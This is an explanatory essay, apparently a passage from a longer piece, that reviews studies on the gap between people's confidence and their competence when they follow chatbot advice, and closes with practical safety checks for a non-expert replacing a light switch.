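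These experiments show that people can like bad financial advice as much as good advice. Every participant had an AI adviser, so the experiments don't show whether a chatbot leaves people worse off than a web search would. Participants also didn't invest real money or say how sure they were of their rankings.

In March 2026, researchers from MIT Sloan and Stanford released a simulation of what would happen if people followed a chatbot's financial advice for years. According to RinggitPlus' *Should You Trust ChatGPT With Your Money?*, the advice was better than expected, but its quality depended heavily on how the question was asked. Novices may struggle to ask good questions, and the simulation assumed that people would follow the advice.

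### The survey about people who lost money

News articles often quote a more worrying figure from a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. A finance professor cites it in PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026). The survey came from Pearl.com, which sells access to human experts and so has a commercial interest in people distrusting chatbots.

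Kessel (2025), in *Nearly 1 in 5 People Who Took Financial Advice from AI*, is inconsistent about whom the 19% who lost money represent. The headline refers to people who took financial advice from AI, but the text refers to Americans in general. The second reading is hard to believe. Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice* reports that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT in 2025. If 19% of all adults had lost money through a chatbot's advice, that would equal more than half the number who had used ChatGPT at all.

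Even with a clear answer to that question, the survey couldn't show how often chatbot advice causes harm. People can lose $100 on a sensible investment when the market falls, and they might have lost more by following a friend's advice or their own hunch. The published figure also leaves out how many people gained. Measuring harm would require comparing similar people who did and didn't use a chatbot, and counting gains as well as losses.

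Surveys of satisfaction have the opposite weakness, because they record what users think of the advice without testing whether it was good. WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* reports on a survey of 4,000 people by JD Power, a data company. In the previous three months, 40% had used AI to help manage their finances, and more than a third of those users said the advice had helped them make smarter decisions. People who couldn't tell a well-informed adviser from an ill-informed one might say the same about advice from either.

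### Single cases and rates of harm

In a similar survey about health from Saudi Arabia, *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 22.3% of participants said they had postponed seeing a doctor because AI had reassured them, and 25.3% said they had sought care because AI recommended it. These answers suggest that people act on chatbot advice, which the experiments with imaginary patients can't show. But the survey doesn't distinguish dangerous delays from sensible decisions to wait out a cold.

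Reassuring chatbot answers could sometimes be better than web search results. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that search results can emphasize severe or unlikely diseases and make people more anxious about their health. A chatbot that reassures people would prevent some needless doctor's visits, but it could also lead some people who need care to stay home.

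Warnings from safety organisations don't show how often chatbot advice goes wrong either. ECRI, a nonprofit that works on patient safety, named the medical use of AI chatbots the most significant health technology hazard for 2026. Science News reports that ECRI's examples include wrong diagnoses and recommendations of dangerous products.

News stories about injuries from chatbot advice are poor evidence of the risk per question, partly because so many people ask. According to Science News, ChatGPT receives more than 40 million health questions a day. If one in a million led to a serious injury, there would be more than 40 injuries a day, enough for constant news coverage, even though the risk from any one question would be tiny. The same coverage could appear if the risk were much higher and most injuries went unreported.

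Many cases of harm from bad chatbot advice would probably go unreported. In the Saudi survey, 66% of those who answered a question about their doctor's opinion hadn't told a doctor or other health professional that they used AI. A doctor who treats the result of bad advice may therefore never learn where the advice came from.

There is even less evidence on home repair, electrical work and household chemicals. Nobody seems to have counted how many people have followed a chatbot's instructions for such jobs without harm, so even well-documented injury reports can't be turned into a rate. If the woman with the light switch does the job safely, nobody will record it. Even if a loose screw starts a fire a year later, investigators may find the screw but have no reason to ask where her instructions came from.

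## What brings confidence closer to competence

The gap between confidence and competence can narrow when people become less sure of themselves or get better at the task. Making people less sure is risky alone, since they may start rejecting good advice along with bad. Researchers have tried changing the chatbot's answers, how people work with it, and what they know about using it. In practical work, it may help more if people discover their mistakes sooner.

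### Answers that express doubt

A chatbot can warn people when an answer might be wrong. In an early test in September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024). Three groups saw an AI search engine's answer to each question, based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the eight answers were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems". Everyone could also search the web.

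| Group | Correct answers | Confidence in own answers (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 63.9% | 4.30 |
| AI, first-person doubt | 72.8% | 4.34 |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 67.9% | 4.27 |
| No AI | 74.2% | 4.22 |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people's accuracy rose by 9 points while their confidence in their own answers stayed about the same, which narrowed the gap between the two. They were less confident in the AI's answers (3.66 out of 5, compared with 3.95) and searched the web more often after a doubtful answer than after a firm one (34% of the time, compared with 23%). Impersonal doubt had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

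Nearly all the people without AI searched the web, and they got the most questions right without being any more confident than the people who used AI. An AI that was wrong half the time therefore left its users more overconfident than web search did. Having the AI express doubt in the first person removed most of that extra overconfidence, but it also made people less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25).

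Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers would express doubt, so a right answer was as likely to sound doubtful as a wrong one. In the first-person group, doubt about a right answer lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%, and doubt about a wrong one raised it from 43.6% to 52.0%. The balance depends on p, the share of the AI's answers that are right:

points lost = 3.0 × p

points gained = 8.4 × (1 − p)

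If the effects were the same with other models, random doubt would do more harm than good once a model was right more than about 74% of the time. This figure is rough because the researchers hadn't planned the analysis behind it.

When a model is more accurate, its expressions of doubt help users only if they are concentrated on the wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and expresses doubt about 20 answers. If it picks them at random, 18 will be right and 2 wrong, and its users will get about 0.4 fewer answers right. If it picks 8 of its 10 wrong answers and only 12 right ones, they will get about 0.3 more right. Both effects are small. Developers could use a model's internal confidence to decide which answers to express doubt about, since Steyvers and colleagues found that it was a fairly good guide to which answers were right.

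Showing people a model's confidence can also make them too sure. In an experiment with 1,364 people, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that seeing a model's answers raised people's confidence, especially when the model also stated its confidence. If that stated confidence is higher than the model's accuracy warrants, users who rely on it will be overconfident too.

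Even an accurate confidence figure helps only people who understand it. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people about labels such as "85% confident". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Someone who reads the label that way will check less because of it.

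The same researchers then showed 5,151 people a single chatbot answer about caring for a houseplant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood-pressure drug. People rated answers marked high-confidence only slightly more accurate than those marked low-confidence (3.77 versus 3.62 out of 5).

The way a model's uncertainty is displayed can also affect people's confidence in themselves. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw the uncertainty word by word were surer of their own answers than people who saw a coarser display, but confidence in the model's answers did not reliably differ. A developer who asked people only whether they trusted the model would miss this effect.

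### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A chatbot can also give people something to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) gave 308 people eight hard trivia questions with an AI answer to each. Half the answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, both using GPT-4o, supplied the material in the summer of 2024. People could open the links but couldn't run their own searches.

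| What came with the answer | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Confidence when AI was wrong (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.43 |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 |

When the AI was wrong, an explanation made people more confident, but they did slightly worse, which widened the gap between confidence and competence. Sources raised accuracy by 10 points, but they also raised confidence. Because confidence was rated on a seven-point scale, it's unclear which rose more. People who saw both an explanation and sources were the most confident, but they were hardly more accurate than people who saw only the answer.

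People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70% of the time) than when it didn't (83%). One such explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Only three explanations had such contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. Better models may also contradict themselves less often, which would leave people with fewer clues when an answer is wrong.

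Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When the AI's answer was wrong, people got 37% of questions right if they clicked and 24% if they didn't. When the AI's answer was right, they got 82% right if they clicked and 75% if they didn't. People chose whether to click, so those who did may just have been more careful. They also spent about two minutes on a question when they clicked, compared with one minute when they didn't.

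The links in this experiment were real and mostly relevant. Broken or irrelevant links would help less, but might still make an answer look well researched. One person Warren's team interviewed said a link made it seem as if the AI "actually went in and did research".

### Rejecting bad advice without rejecting good advice

Most ways of reducing over-reliance may also increase under-reliance. Based on the trivia experiment, giving people only sources, rather than sources and explanations, would raise their accuracy by about 9 points when the AI was wrong but lower it by 6.5 points when the AI was right. Leaving out the explanations would therefore improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 43% of the time.

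The best balance also depends on what each mistake costs. Counting every mistake equally, random first-person doubt stopped being worthwhile once the AI was right about 74% of the time. If following a wrong answer does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the limit rises to about 98%:

20 × 8.4 × (1 − p) = 3.0 × p

That may be a reasonable weighting for the woman with the light switch. Following a wrong instruction could give her a shock or start a fire, while rejecting a correct one would mean losing an hour or paying an electrician. For someone answering biology questions, the two mistakes are closer to equally serious. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study already trusted their chatbots too little, so more doubt would probably have lowered their scores.

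What people can do after rejecting an answer also matters. In the medical experiment, people could search the web, and those who relied on web search alone got 74% right. A person with no other source may have to guess. Checking a source can reduce both kinds of mistake, because it gives people a reason to keep a right answer as well as to drop a wrong one.

### Making people think before they get the answer

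Another approach is to design the chatbot so that users have to do more. In the winter of 2025–26, Eleftheriou and colleagues had 85 participants, mostly students, use Llama 4 Maverick to learn an academic concept and solve a puzzle about weighing coins. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a plain chatbot or one of three modified versions. One asked people to explain the answer back in their own words, another raised counterarguments and common misconceptions, and the third gave hints instead of a full solution. Afterwards, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered a question that a researcher marked.

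On the concept task, people who used the plain chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 and scored 1.90 out of 3. Those who had to explain the answer back rated theirs at 4.32 and scored 2.36. The two scales are hard to compare directly, but confidence was lower and marks were higher, so the gap must have been smaller. The evidence is weak because the difference in marks could be due to chance. The plain chatbot also gave longer answers and lacked the quizzes and summaries that the other versions offered, so explaining may not have been the only cause.

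Hints produced the clearest improvement in competence. On the coin puzzle, people who got hints scored 1.14 standard deviations higher than people with the plain chatbot, who averaged 1.40 out of 4. Hints didn't reliably make the work feel more demanding.

Explaining took effort, and on the concept task, people who exchanged more messages with the version that asked for explanations tended to be more frustrated. Some didn't realise that they were the ones being asked to explain. People could skip the work with the counterarguments, and they answered only about one in three of the questions meant to challenge them. Eleftheriou and colleagues also worry that people will abandon a tool that makes them feel less capable, even if it makes their confidence more accurate.

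Making people wait for help has been less successful. In Ballotti's doctoral dissertation, *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration* (2026), people watched a statistics lecture and then practised with AI throughout, with AI after a delay, or without AI. They then predicted their scores on a test they would take without help. People who had AI throughout predicted lower scores than people who had none, and practising with AI harmed their learning. The delay didn't reliably improve learning, although earlier research had found that people judge their own ability better when help comes late.

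Ballotti found that confidence and competence fell together, although earlier work on outside help would predict overconfidence. Constant access to AI still left people less able to do statistics, so accurate confidence is not enough if the aim is to learn.

People may also know that a chatbot is harming their learning and keep using it. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a three-month study of chess clubs by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues. Students who could ask an AI tutor for help at any time improved by 30%, while those who got only controlled, automatic help improved by 64%. Bastani compares the tutor to a jar of cookies in a kitchen cabinet. The students needed limits on access more than a warning.

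But access to AI can also improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates who studied a new topic with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test than those without it, and the benefit was still there a week later. The students with AI spent less time writing and more time looking for information, which partly explains the gain. Delaying or limiting access might have left students like these less competent.

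### Training people to use chatbots

People can also learn to ask for better help. In *Improving Student-AI Interaction Through Pedagogical Prompting*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) taught 22 students who had recently finished their first programming course to write prompts that make a chatbot act as a tutor. A good prompt had six parts, including the student's level, the exact difficulty and an instruction not to give away the solution. Few students mentioned their level before the training, but most did afterwards.

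Students' confidence that they could use chatbots to learn rose from 3.72 to 4.63 out of 5 after the training. Before it, their confidence had little relation to how well they wrote prompts (a correlation of −0.15, which could easily be chance). Afterwards, the more confident students tended to write better prompts (a correlation of 0.54).

The new correlation is encouraging, but it would also appear if every student overrated themselves by the same amount. With so few students, the true correlation could be anywhere from just above zero to about 0.8. The study had no comparison group, and its test measured how well students wrote prompts, not how much programming they learned from the answers.

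The training system also told students what was wrong with their prompts. That feedback, rather than what they learned about chatbots, may have helped them judge themselves. General familiarity with AI doesn't seem to be enough, since the ChatGPT users who claimed the best technical understanding of AI overestimated their law-school scores the most.

Six of the 22 students were reluctant to use the method at least some of the time, and three complained that the prompts were too long. Four found the training noticeably frustrating, and some said the system had rejected prompts they thought were good enough.

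### Finding out whether the work is right

Learning whether a chatbot's answer was right can change people's trust in it far more than a confidence label does. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, which label people saw made no reliable difference to their trust once they knew whether the chatbot had been right. Among those who had seen a confidence label or similar wording, trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. It fell most when a wrong answer had come with high confidence. But a single answer is poor evidence of a chatbot's accuracy, so some of these people may have gone from trusting it too much to trusting it too little.

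Repeated feedback should help people judge more accurately. It made Jones and colleagues' students warier of wrong answers but not of right ones. Combined with payment for accuracy, it also helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject bad advice.

In practical work, nobody may be there to mark the answer, so the person needs a test that gives different results for good and bad work. Suppose the woman with the light switch thinks there is an 80% chance that she has tightened every terminal properly. Suppose also that the lamp comes on in 99% of sound jobs and in 90% of jobs with a loose wire. After seeing it come on, the chance that her work is sound is:

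(0.80 × 0.99) / (0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.81

The lit lamp should therefore make her barely more confident. Now suppose she turns the power off and tugs gently on each wire. To use invented percentages, if all the wires hold in 99% of sound jobs but in only 20% of jobs with a loose wire, the chance that her wiring is sound rises to 95% when they all hold and drops to 5% when one moves. So she should trust the tug more than the lamp, even though a lamp coming on feels like success.

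A trial run on scrap material lets people make mistakes where they do no harm. It can also correct their confidence before they start the real task, as holding the pins did for people who had watched a juggler. A trial run takes time and materials, sometimes raises a false alarm, and reveals only the mistakes it can reproduce. Fixing a spare piece of cable into an old switch shows whether someone can strip a wire and tighten a screw, but not whether they can identify the wires in their wall.

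### What to do at the light switch

Before touching anything, the woman can photograph the old switch. Once she has turned off the breaker and confirmed that the wires are dead, she can open the switch and photograph which wire goes to which terminal. She can then compare the chatbot's instructions with the photographs, which don't depend on how well she described the switch. She can also ask the chatbot what she would see if its instructions didn't fit her switch, and look for those signs before she disconnects anything.

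A non-expert who explains an electrical job back to the chatbot, especially why each step matters, may find gaps in her understanding. But the chatbot might confirm a mistake that came from its own instructions, so the manufacturer's leaflet or an electrician would be a more independent check.

She should also check her tester, because a dead battery can make a live wire look dead. She should try it on a socket she knows is live, then on the wires at the switch, then on the live socket again. This takes a minute and guards against a mistake that could kill her. If the tester still shows power at the switch after she has turned off the breaker, she should stop and call an electrician.

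She should decide before she begins what else would make her stop, because giving up will be harder once the old switch is in pieces. She should call an electrician if the wires don't match the instructions, if any insulation is scorched or brittle, or if a wire won't stay put when she tugs it. If the breaker trips or the switch buzzes or feels hot after the power is back on, she should turn the circuit off and call. She should also check beforehand whether local rules allow her to do the work.

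She can't safely check everything herself. Finding out whether the switch interrupts the live wire or the neutral may require measurements with the power on, which an electrician should take. If her photographs don't match the chatbot's instructions about which wire is which, asking the chatbot again may only produce a more convincing explanation of the same mistake.
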